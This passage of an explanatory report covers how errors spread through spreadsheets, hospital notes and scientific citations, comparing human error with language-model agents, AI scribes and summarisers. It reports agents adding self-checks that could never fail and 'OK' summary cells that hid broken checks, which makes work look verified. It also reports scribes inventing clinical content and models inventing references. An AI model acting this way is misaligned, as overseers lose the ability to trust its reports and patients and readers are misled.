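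Thorne and Collins recommend comparing a spreadsheet's output with an independently calculated or recorded figure. That would catch an error like Sutter County's before payment. It would help less with Reinhart and Rogoff's average, because the only way to get an independent figure was to redo the calculation from the original data.

### Spreadsheets that models build

Panko's experiments often used the Wall task, in which people work out the price of building a garden wall from a short description. Between 24% and 35% of the spreadsheets were wrong, depending on the group. Thorne gave the task to language models in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025). Sixteen gave the right prices and four gave wrong ones, so the models did slightly better than people. However, the task may have been in their training data, because researchers have used it since the 1990s.

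The four models that mispriced a brick wall gave only two different answers. Mistral and an older GPT-4 both gave £2,371.20, while models from Meta and Google both gave £1,996.80. The correct price was £1,622.40. An office that used a second company's model to check the first could have found that both gave the same wrong figure. Different people also make the same mistakes on this task, commonly leaving out the crew size or the number of days.

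Current models can attempt far larger jobs. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agents on building 101 financial models from scratch, some of which would take an experienced person up to 33 hours. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. A spreadsheet could fail because of its layout or because it was hard to reuse, so this figure understates the agents' numerical accuracy. On numerical answers alone, the best agent got everything right in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45% of the hard ones.

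The agents' wrong answers had much the same causes as the errors in the students' spreadsheets. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the numerically wrong attempts came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement. For example, one agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month, and another compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. Another 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko's figures for students were 84% and 16%, although the two studies define their categories differently.

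Less capable agents made more mistakes that were easy to see. Building and delivery problems, such as blank answer cells or formulas that displayed an error message, caused 47% of their wrong attempts. Stronger models seem to make fewer of the errors that a user would notice first. Similarly, the better models in the document-editing experiments deleted less but still corrupted what remained.

Different agents can also make the same misreading. In one task with 130 questions about a company's finances, seven agents answered one question with the balance of the shareholders' capital, 933.6 million, instead of the cash flow from it, 26.4 million. Only one agent answered every question correctly.

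*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests models on partly complete workbooks. Its financial modelling tasks required changes to an average of 1,165 cells. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of the cells right but completed only 34% of the workbooks without an error. The remaining 10.3% of cells includes derived errors, so it is not a cell error rate in Panko's sense. One wrong assumption near the start of a workbook can make hundreds of later cells wrong. If the wrong cells had been independent, almost no workbook would have been fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in some workbooks, as in the spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited.

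### Models as inspectors and readers

Thorne also asked 20 models to find 12 planted errors in a simple profit and loss spreadsheet. They found between 2 and 12 of the errors, and their average of 67% was close to the human average of 60%. Several missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. A second test used four subtler mistakes in formulas for classifying triangles. ChatGPT-4.5, which had found 11 of the 12 errors in the first test, found none of these, and no model noticed that two of the formulas returned the wrong side. Both tests were small and used models from 2025.

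In the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the model gets no description of the error or its location. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected half of the affected cells on average, but repaired only 12% of the workbooks completely. It restored 87% of the cells affected by a wrong sign, but only 18% of those affected by formulas that showed an error message. The message makes the error easy to notice, but the cause may be on another sheet. The best model restored 38% of the cells affected by wrong averages, the general kind of error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

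Results from Poeltl and colleagues' grading system support the warning about planted errors. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each spreadsheet met a list of criteria. The model missed 3.4% of the problems they created by deliberately breaking a criterion, and 11.1% of the problems that experts had found in real attempts by agents. Both rates are far lower than those of human inspectors, but the model was checking one stated criterion at a time, which is much easier than searching a spreadsheet for any kind of error.

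Models leave things out even when they only have to read a spreadsheet. In *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), professionals wrote 70 requests about complete workbooks and data files, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, fully satisfied the criteria in 38.3% of attempts. The professionals chose kinds of work in which models had already failed, so the score on ordinary requests is probably higher. Garre and colleagues examined four failures closely, and in each the answer omitted evidence that was in the file. In one, a model asked to list tenancies whose rent could change missed three on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. Human inspectors also have trouble spotting omissions, and a list missing three tenancies looks complete to anyone who doesn't open the workbook.

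Larger files can reduce accuracy for models as well as people. Code inspection sessions are limited because inspectors tire. Models don't tire, but in *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 80% of questions correctly overall and only 55% on a file with 152 companies and eight funds. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 82% on the same file, so the decline isn't inevitable.

### Where the human evidence stops applying

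Experiments from the 1990s are still a reasonable guide to human error rates because those rates change slowly. According to Panko, they stop falling appreciably after about six months of experience. Results for models go out of date much faster. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher on GDP.xlsx than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best models at the start of 2026. Even the studies published in March and June that year describe models that offices may no longer use.

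The pattern of errors may also change. Thorne and Collins expect models to make fewer typing mistakes but to repeat a wrong formula wherever they use it. People do this too when they copy formulas, which is why one instance of error covered ten cells in the audits. A model can write every formula separately and still make the same mistake in each. An inspector who looks for formulas that differ from their neighbours will then miss the mistake.

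It is also unclear whether adding model inspectors would help as much as adding human ones. Panko's teams of three found more errors than individuals did because each member found some that the others missed. The identical wrong prices in the Wall task and the seven identical misreadings suggest that models may miss more of the same errors, but none of these studies tested a team of models as inspectors.

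Models also build checks into their own spreadsheets, and these can make errors look verified. Poeltl and colleagues describe a forecast in which an agent set each future value to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the value lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls within that range, so the check could never fail. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" when some of the checks behind it were broken. One such cell counted only checks that displayed the word "FAIL", not those that displayed an error message.

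The audits by Powell and colleagues relied on developers who could explain what a doubtful formula was supposed to do. A person who asked a model for a spreadsheet and never studied its formulas can't explain them. An auditor would have to work out the intended calculation from the original instructions, the same step at which the strongest agents made most of their mistakes.

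## Studies of copied and machine-written clinical notes

A hospital record is a document pipeline that staff extend every day. A doctor often starts today's note from yesterday's and updates what has changed. When the patient goes home, a doctor condenses the notes into a discharge summary, which the patient's own doctor may use to decide on treatment. Staff also send parts of the record in referral letters to people who have never met the patient, and coders turn the record into the codes that determine what the hospital can bill.

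Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, give a made-up example of how information gets lost between notes. A woman of 34 who takes the contraceptive pill develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. The emergency note, or a later summary of it, is cut down to the diagnosis and the start of a blood thinner. Both details are true, but the flight, the pill and her low oxygen level are now scattered around the chart, and the next clinician may read only the short version. They recommend reviewing hospital records before billing, and Smith works for a company that reviews such records.

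### Statements that outlive the facts

Health record software lets clinicians paste passages from old notes or carry a whole note forward to the next day. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 clinicians and students at an academic health centre in Oregon. All of them said copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had copied. They also described benefits, such as avoiding mistakes in retyping radiology reports, and several clinicians said they could not finish their work without copying.

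A sentence copied into a clinical note looks the same as a new one. It has today's date and signature, so a reader can't tell when anyone last checked it. A reader may also mistake five daily copies for five separate observations.

Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, observed a copying error on a surgical team at Stanford. After staff removed a patient's feeding tube, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) recorded the removal in the plan at the end of the note. But the resident had started from the previous day's note, and another part of the text still described the tube as in place. A consistency check could have caught the contradiction, but if the resident had forgotten to record the removal, only checking the patient or the orders would have exposed the error.

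### Copied text in intensive care

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) measured copying in 60,127 daily notes from one American intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. The record software logs whether each character was typed or dictated, inserted from a template, or copied. The table compares residents' notes with those of attendings, the senior doctors responsible for the patients.

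| | Residents, 2017 | Residents, 2022 | Attendings, 2017 | Attendings, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 9,196 | 11,092 | 1,775 | 1,807 |
| Copied | 42% | 56% | 5% | 5% |
| From templates | 36% | 33% | 60% | 54% |
| Typed or dictated | 18% | 9% | 22% | 23% |

By 2022, residents wrote less than a tenth of a typical note from scratch. The shares don't add up to 100%, probably because they are medians.

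One reviewer then took a random sample of 180 residents' notes from 2022, of which 173 were usable. The reviewer hid everything except the copied text and compared it with the medication record, signed orders, radiology reports and specialists' recommendations. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%), an average of about three per note across all 173. The other 14% had no errors, compared with about 5% expected if errors had fallen at random. The errors were therefore somewhat concentrated in certain notes, though much less than in the spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited.

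Omissions made up 320 of the errors. One plan, for example, left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 143 were statements that contradicted the record, such as a note that staff were withholding a sedating drug the patient was still getting. The remaining 58, or 11%, were statements that were true when written but no longer were. One note described a patient's oxygen measurement as improving and a heart drug as being stopped, although the measurement had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug.

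Grattan and colleagues don't give separate rates for errors that copying created and errors it carried forward. The 58 outdated statements are the closest measure, but they probably understate the errors carried forward. The reviewer counted "No new imaging", copied from a two-day-old note, as a contradiction rather than an outdated statement, although it may well have been true when it was written. Similarly, a plan copied from a note written before the patient started a drug would count as an omission.

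The reviewer never checked the typed text, so the study also can't show that copied text is less accurate. The best evidence that copying itself matters is that notes with a larger copied share had more outdated statements. That correlation was weak (0.22), and the other two kinds of error showed no such pattern.

Nobody checked the attendings' notes by hand, so the study doesn't show whether attendings corrected the residents' errors or repeated them.

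### What senior doctors do with copied errors

Lee and colleagues spent six months at Stanford, where they interviewed 15 surgeons and other staff and observed the department for about 100 hours. Some attendings reread the residents' notes, corrected them and added their own summaries. Others accepted minor errors and signed with standard phrases such as "as above". When an attending signs this way without checking the text, any error in it appears to have been reviewed.

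Clinicians who noticed an error didn't always correct it. One surgeon, who never closes skin with staples, read a note that described a wound as closed with staples, a phrase that had come from another note. The surgeon had no time to correct the error and didn't tell the note's author. Another said that errors in copied notes "compound upon each other", but that anyone who edited every note would spend far more time at the computer than with patients.

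The same surgeon could be more permissive on a busy day than on a quiet one. Experienced attendings tended to let more errors stand than junior ones, who spent more time on small corrections. Lee and colleagues didn't count errors, so their study gives no detection rate.

Some of these errors may do little harm inside the team. A nurse practitioner told the researchers that nobody reads the notes in full and that what matters is how staff present a patient aloud on rounds. But a family doctor who receives only the discharge summary has no spoken account to check it against.

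### Human notes without AI

Human-written notes, the baseline for judging AI-written ones, leave out a great deal. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 ward-round visits to 78 surgical patients at two Australian hospitals and compared what the team said with what the intern wrote. A senior clinician first marked the points whose omission could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge.

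Of 1,230 such points, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly, left out 28.3% and recorded 4.1% wrongly. The paper's abstract counts the last two groups together as omissions, which gives its figure of nearly a third. For 11% of patients, the notes contained at least one wrong plan. In one case, a doctor wanted a urinary catheter removed because of the risk of infection, but the plan in the note was to leave it in. In another, 20 ml of fluid from an abdominal drain was recorded as 280 ml. A patient who complained of nausea was recorded as feeling well and denying nausea.

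Interns' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and more experienced interns did no better. Panko similarly found that experience barely improves spreadsheet accuracy after the first few months. Everyone knew about the camera, so notes written under ordinary conditions may be less accurate. The study didn't track whether the missing or wrong points affected patients' care.

### Drafts from AI scribes

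An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Because the draft is based on that conversation, using a scribe may reduce copying from earlier notes. In a network of emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in notes written with a scribe, but the researchers didn't check whether those notes were accurate.

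Reported error rates depend heavily on how researchers look for errors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real consultations into scripts and had people read them aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents who had played the doctors found errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). There were 127 errors in all, 88 of them omissions.

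*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 doctors at a Californian health system who used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts from their own clinics. The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the scribe had misattributed real remarks or included them by mistake. They reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts.

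The doctors in the second study probably missed some omissions, because they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and had no transcript. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor can recognise a false statement by reading it, but has to remember the missing information to notice an omission.

Nineteen of Taylor and colleagues' drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. In a separate sample of 960 notes, doctors signed 14.9% without changing a word. If doctors were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as any other, about 0.8% of notes would have kept a serious error this way, or roughly 60 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot. The true number could be lower, because doctors may edit bad drafts more often, or higher, because an edited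 note can still contain the error.

*One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes already in use, describes several errors that a reader of the finished note would have little reason to question. A doctor arranged for a heart tracing if an appointment was free, and the note recorded it as done. A patient recalled a long-term blood sugar result of about 7.7%, which the note recorded as a definite 7.0%. Another patient had swollen, red knees, but the note recorded the patient as denying both swelling and redness. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the thumb splint as fitted.

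A scribe can win official approval even if its notes are inaccurate. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor submitted notes on the same two simulated consultations. Nine scribes invented content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. The evaluators noted these errors, but accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, and a vendor could get zero for it and still be approved.

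These figures count vendors, so they don't show how often a scribe makes a mistake in ordinary use. They do suggest that different scribes tend to make errors in the same places, since most got a drug wrong on the same two recordings. Doctors in Ontario received guidance to review the drafts but didn't have to confirm that they had. Health experts cautioned that the results apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank.

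### Errors in speech recognition

Early concern about scribes focused on speech recognition. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested, more often when speakers paused for a long time. Such inventions now seem to be a small part of the problem. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* tested 68 orthopaedic notes and found one with a repeated three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. Five others had serious errors because the scribe mixed background talk or fragments of conversation into the wrong parts of the note.

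AI scribes still mishear words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an October 2026 account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will notice "plant care" in a list of drugs, but is less likely to notice a heart tracing wrongly recorded as done, because it looks like any other entry.

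### Errors followed into the next document

Few clinical studies follow a known error from one step to the next. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The student playing the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes, and two commercial AI scribes wrote notes from the recordings. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the mistakes and the other's 12.

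One scribe repeated eight of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, and the other repeated all ten. They repeated only three and two, respectively, of the ten mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words. The recordings contained the original speech as well as the interpretation, so the scribes could sometimes recover what the interpreter had lost. One restored a mention of a child's wheezing from the Spanish after the interpreter had left it out.

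Some of the interpreter's omissions led to false statements in the notes. A patient said they didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied both symptoms. A later doctor could reasonably use that denial to rule out some kinds of bleeding. If these false denials don't count as repeated mistakes, the totals fall to nine and eleven.

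A note can accurately record what the clinician said and still hide a mistake. The clinician told the patient to take a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so anyone who read them later would conclude that the patient knew the right interval.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests the next hand-off, from a note to a summary. The researchers planted unconfirmed diagnoses in clinical notes and had six language models summarise the records. All six carried some of the diagnoses into their summaries. They almost always kept "possible" or a similar word, and presented at most 0.6% as confirmed. This is better than Belem and colleagues' work on other texts might suggest, since they found that models often make claims more certain when rewriting them. But a possible diagnosis that no clinician suspected can still lead to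 unnecessary tests, and scores for the overall quality of the documents didn't reveal the problem.

### Machine summaries and human summaries

Several studies compare AI-written notes and summaries with human ones. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors in San Francisco assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. The model's summaries contained more errors, but its errors were no more harmful on average than the doctors'. The reviewers liked both kinds of summary about equally.

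*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated family-practice records and found almost the same number of inaccuracies in each kind of summary. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The scribe's notes scored higher for thoroughness and slightly lower for accuracy than the notes they were paired with.

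| Measure | Written by clinicians | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per discharge summary | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Potential harm per discharge summary (0 to 7) | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Inaccuracies found in family-practice summaries | 12 | 11 |
| Accuracy of outpatient notes (0 to 5) | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thoroughness of outpatient notes (0 to 5) | 3.94 | 4.56 |

The San Francisco summaries date from July 2024, so the difference in errors may have shrunk or disappeared with newer models. A similar study at NYU Langone Health, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), found that the AI drafts needed less editing than doctors' drafts but contained more invented content. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, while the senior doctors who reviewed them flagged more inaccuracies.

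Some of the models' errors would pass a check of the facts that seem most important. In the family-practice study, a summary correctly stated that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medicine, but wrongly gave worsening disease as the reason. The doctor had raised the dose only because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't yet been done. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". The diagnosis was still right, but the severity can affect whether a patient needs an operation.

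In a ten-week pilot at Stanford in 2025, *MedAgentBrief*, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all the signed notes from a patient's stay every night and emailed the doctor a summary. It wrote 384 summaries, and doctors used 219 of them, with edits, in the final discharge documents. They gave feedback on 100, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 of these could have done no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

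Stanford University (2026) described the summaries as safe. The doctors rated none of the 100 as likely to cause severe harm, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The pilot was also limited to one ward with less seriously ill patients. The system works from signed notes, so even a faithful summary would repeat any outdated statement that a doctor had copied into them, and checking the summary against the notes would not reveal the error.

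### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In a case in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), a false diagnosis passed from a summary into a patient's care. Nolan (2025) reviewed the patient's records for *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, an article in *Fortune*. The patient was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An entry in his family doctor's records from around that time, labelled as the work of an AI tool called Annie, did not mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, breathlessness, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

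Annie, made by Anima Health, suggests a summary and diagnostic codes for each incoming document, and a member of staff has to approve them. An NHS representative, Matthew Noble, said that the employee who handled this document had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The false entry therefore went into the record as approved by a person.

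The patient later received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, which he assumed was an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, the patient said he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through his records together. Like the officials in Sutter County who noticed the extra school money, he had knowledge from a source the error hadn't affected.

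The records support the account of the false entry and its label. Noble, who called the case a one-off human error, is the only source for the interrupted correction. The entry and the invitation are probably linked, but Nolan presents the link as a presumption, and nobody has published the screening service's records. The source of the false details is also unclear. The address reads like text from a sample document, so Annie may have summarised the wrong material rather than misread a letter about tonsillitis. Anima didn't answer Nolan's questions.

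An NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly patients might not notice the mistake. An older patient with several illnesses might well have accepted the letter and attended the screening.

### Lost sources and unmeasured harm

Treloar and colleagues could find the missing points because they had video, but for most notes nobody can replay the conversation. The reviewer in the intensive care study could check drugs against the medication record but couldn't check what patients had said about their symptoms, because the note was the only account. If a note wrongly records that a patient denied chest pain, nobody can show the error once the patient has forgotten the visit.

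It can be just as hard to find out who introduced an error. Grattan and colleagues warn that when a passage moves through several notes, the software may credit someone who copied it rather than its first author. Smith and Judeh recommend that hospitals keep the AI draft, the clinician's edits and links to the evidence. Without these records, an investigator can't tell what the model wrote, what the doctor changed or what the coder relied on. Most studies of AI scribes assess drafts before editing, so they don't measure how many errors remain in the signed notes.

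The evidence about harm is weaker still. The severity scores for AI drafts are doctors' opinions of what could happen, and neither the intensive care study nor the ward-round study followed patients' outcomes. Whether scribes' errors have clinical consequences was still an open question in *AI Scribes*, an editorial from February 2026. Very ill patients often get worse for other reasons, so staff may not trace even a serious complication to an error in a note. Grattan and colleagues suggest that hospitals look for copied errors whenever they investigate an adverse event.

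Errors that cause something to happen are easier to discover than errors that prevent something from happening. The man in London knew that his invitation letter was wrong. If a summary had instead left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, the patient might never have received a letter to question.

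## Citation studies of how unsupported claims gain authority

A scientific paper that repeats a claim from an earlier paper normally cites it, so the research literature is a document pipeline with a public record of how claims pass from one document to the next. Anyone can trace a claim back through the citations and find where it changed, which is rarely possible with a hospital chart or a lender's files. Citations are therefore the best evidence of the exact steps by which a weak claim comes to look established. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because a citation shows that an author repeated a claim, not that a reader relied on it.

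### A protein in diseased muscle

Beta amyloid is a protein known for its role in brain injury in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers came to believe that it also builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed this claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

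Four of the papers had experimental data supporting the claim, and six had data weakening or contradicting it. The four supporting papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories. These three found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients and at most five in any of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Authors didn't mention the contrary data, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

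The other 461 citations went to reviews, animal experiments and other papers. Many authors were therefore citing papers that had themselves taken the claim from elsewhere. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next. One review lay on 63% of the paths, and four reviews from a single research group lay on 95%. None of the four contained new data on the claim.

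Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supporting paths, or chains of citations leading to the claim, grew 777-fold to 220,553. Paths grow faster because they multiply. If 20 papers cite a review that cites ten others, those 30 citations create 200 two-step paths. The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of how many people believed the claim.

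Some authors changed the claim as they passed it on. One of the neglected papers had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and had found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later one cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage, although no experiment in between had confirmed the hypothesis. Of 37 citations given for this point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing.

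Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and found at least one of these distortions in eight of them. One proposal used the supposed early appearance of the protein to justify its research plan, though the reviewers might have funded it without that claim.

Greenberg studied only one claim and did not test whether it was true. Classifying citations requires judgement, and a second researcher checked the extracted text for only 17% of the papers. But a simulation supports the conclusion about missing evidence. When Greenberg altered the network so that authors who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary data, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities.

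Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lung. The studies cited one another heavily, but only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to thousands of documents and counts the citation paths that end at a document that gives no source or never made the claim.

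### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. They did not report how long the patients had taken the drugs or whether anyone had followed them after discharge.

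In 2017 the same journal published an analysis of the letter's citations. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 articles that cited it, and two reviewers independently judged how each article described the findings. Of these articles, 439 (72%) cited the letter as evidence that opioids rarely cause addiction, and 491 (81%) didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations of the 1980 letter more than doubled in 1996, around the time the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market.

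The letter may well have been accurate about its own patients. The error came from applying it to a different group, people who took opioids for months or years for chronic pain. According to CBS News, one author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Comparing the articles with the letter would have exposed the error in many of them in under a minute, whereas checking only that the letter existed would have found nothing wrong with any of the 608.

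Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. The counts alone can't establish that, because they don't show how many doctors read the articles or prescribed differently afterwards. Doctors could also have heard the claim elsewhere. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges that they misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

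Company documents give more direct evidence of how research reached prescribers. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* traces scientific articles into presentations for sales staff, who could use them to persuade doctors, and into training courses that drug companies paid for. Official guidelines and professional societies cited some of the same articles. A doctor who read one of these guidelines would have had little reason to look up the original study.

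### Copied misprints

Neither study establishes whether citing authors had read what they cited. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, looked for evidence in misprints. In the cases they studied, the volume, page number and year in a reference to a journal article together contained 8 to 11 digits. Two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake in those digits by chance, so a repeated misprint suggests that one author copied the reference from another.

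Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of the 4,301 citations to it, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times. If each of the 45 began with one author, the other 151 were copies, or about 3.4 for every original mistake.

Simkin and Roychowdhury then assume that authors copy correct references as often as wrong ones. Each reference taken directly from the paper would then lead to about 3.4 copies, and the share of references that authors did not copy would be 1 / (1 + 3.4), or about 23%. Allowing for new misprints made while copying lowers the figure to 22%. The same calculation for 11 other well-known papers gives a range of 11% to 58%. Overall, the researchers estimate that authors copy 70% to 90% of scientific citations.

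In an earlier paper, *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because someone can read a paper carefully and still copy its page number from another reference list to save time. They concede that they can't rigorously rule this out. Authors may also repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next. The method only works for famous papers, since others have too few misprints to count, and famous papers may be the ones that people most often cite from memory or habit.

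Other studies have found different amounts of copying. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a study in which 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book. The paper argues that this figure is too low, because the study assumed that anyone who copied the reference had taken it from that book.

### Summaries that broaden a finding

The authors who cited the opioid letter dropped a limit on whom its findings covered, and language models do this too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, counts a conclusion as generalised if it describes a whole category of people or things without limiting the number, moves a result into the present tense, or recommends an action. In one example, a trial found that particular weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo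 over 26 weeks, but a model called the drug an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease.

The researchers tried three instructions: simply to summarise, to work step by step, and not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
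|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they didn't test this explanation. An office that adds "be accurate" to its instructions can't assume that this reduces the risk.

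Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with short summaries of 100 medical articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in an expert's. University press officers might have generalised more than these experts did, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

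The definition is broad and includes some small changes. For the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equalled the number that changed a finding from past to present tense, whichever instruction was given. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" may have been enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised. Many readers would consider that a much smaller change than leaving out that all the patients were in hospital.

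The tests ended in March 2025, so they don't describe current models, but Belem and colleagues found a related problem, changes in certainty, in a newer model. Repetition adds to the risk. A reviewer who summarises other reviews loses detail in the same way as the AI agents that wrote each note from the previous one.

### References to papers that don't exist

Models can also invent sources. Invented references have appeared in court filings and consultants' reports, but they are easiest to count in research papers because databases list most real publications.

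In a 2026 audit, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) puts the automatic method's precision at 91%, so roughly one in eleven flagged references may have been a false alarm.

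In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. From this increase, and without judging individual references, they estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August 2025 the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

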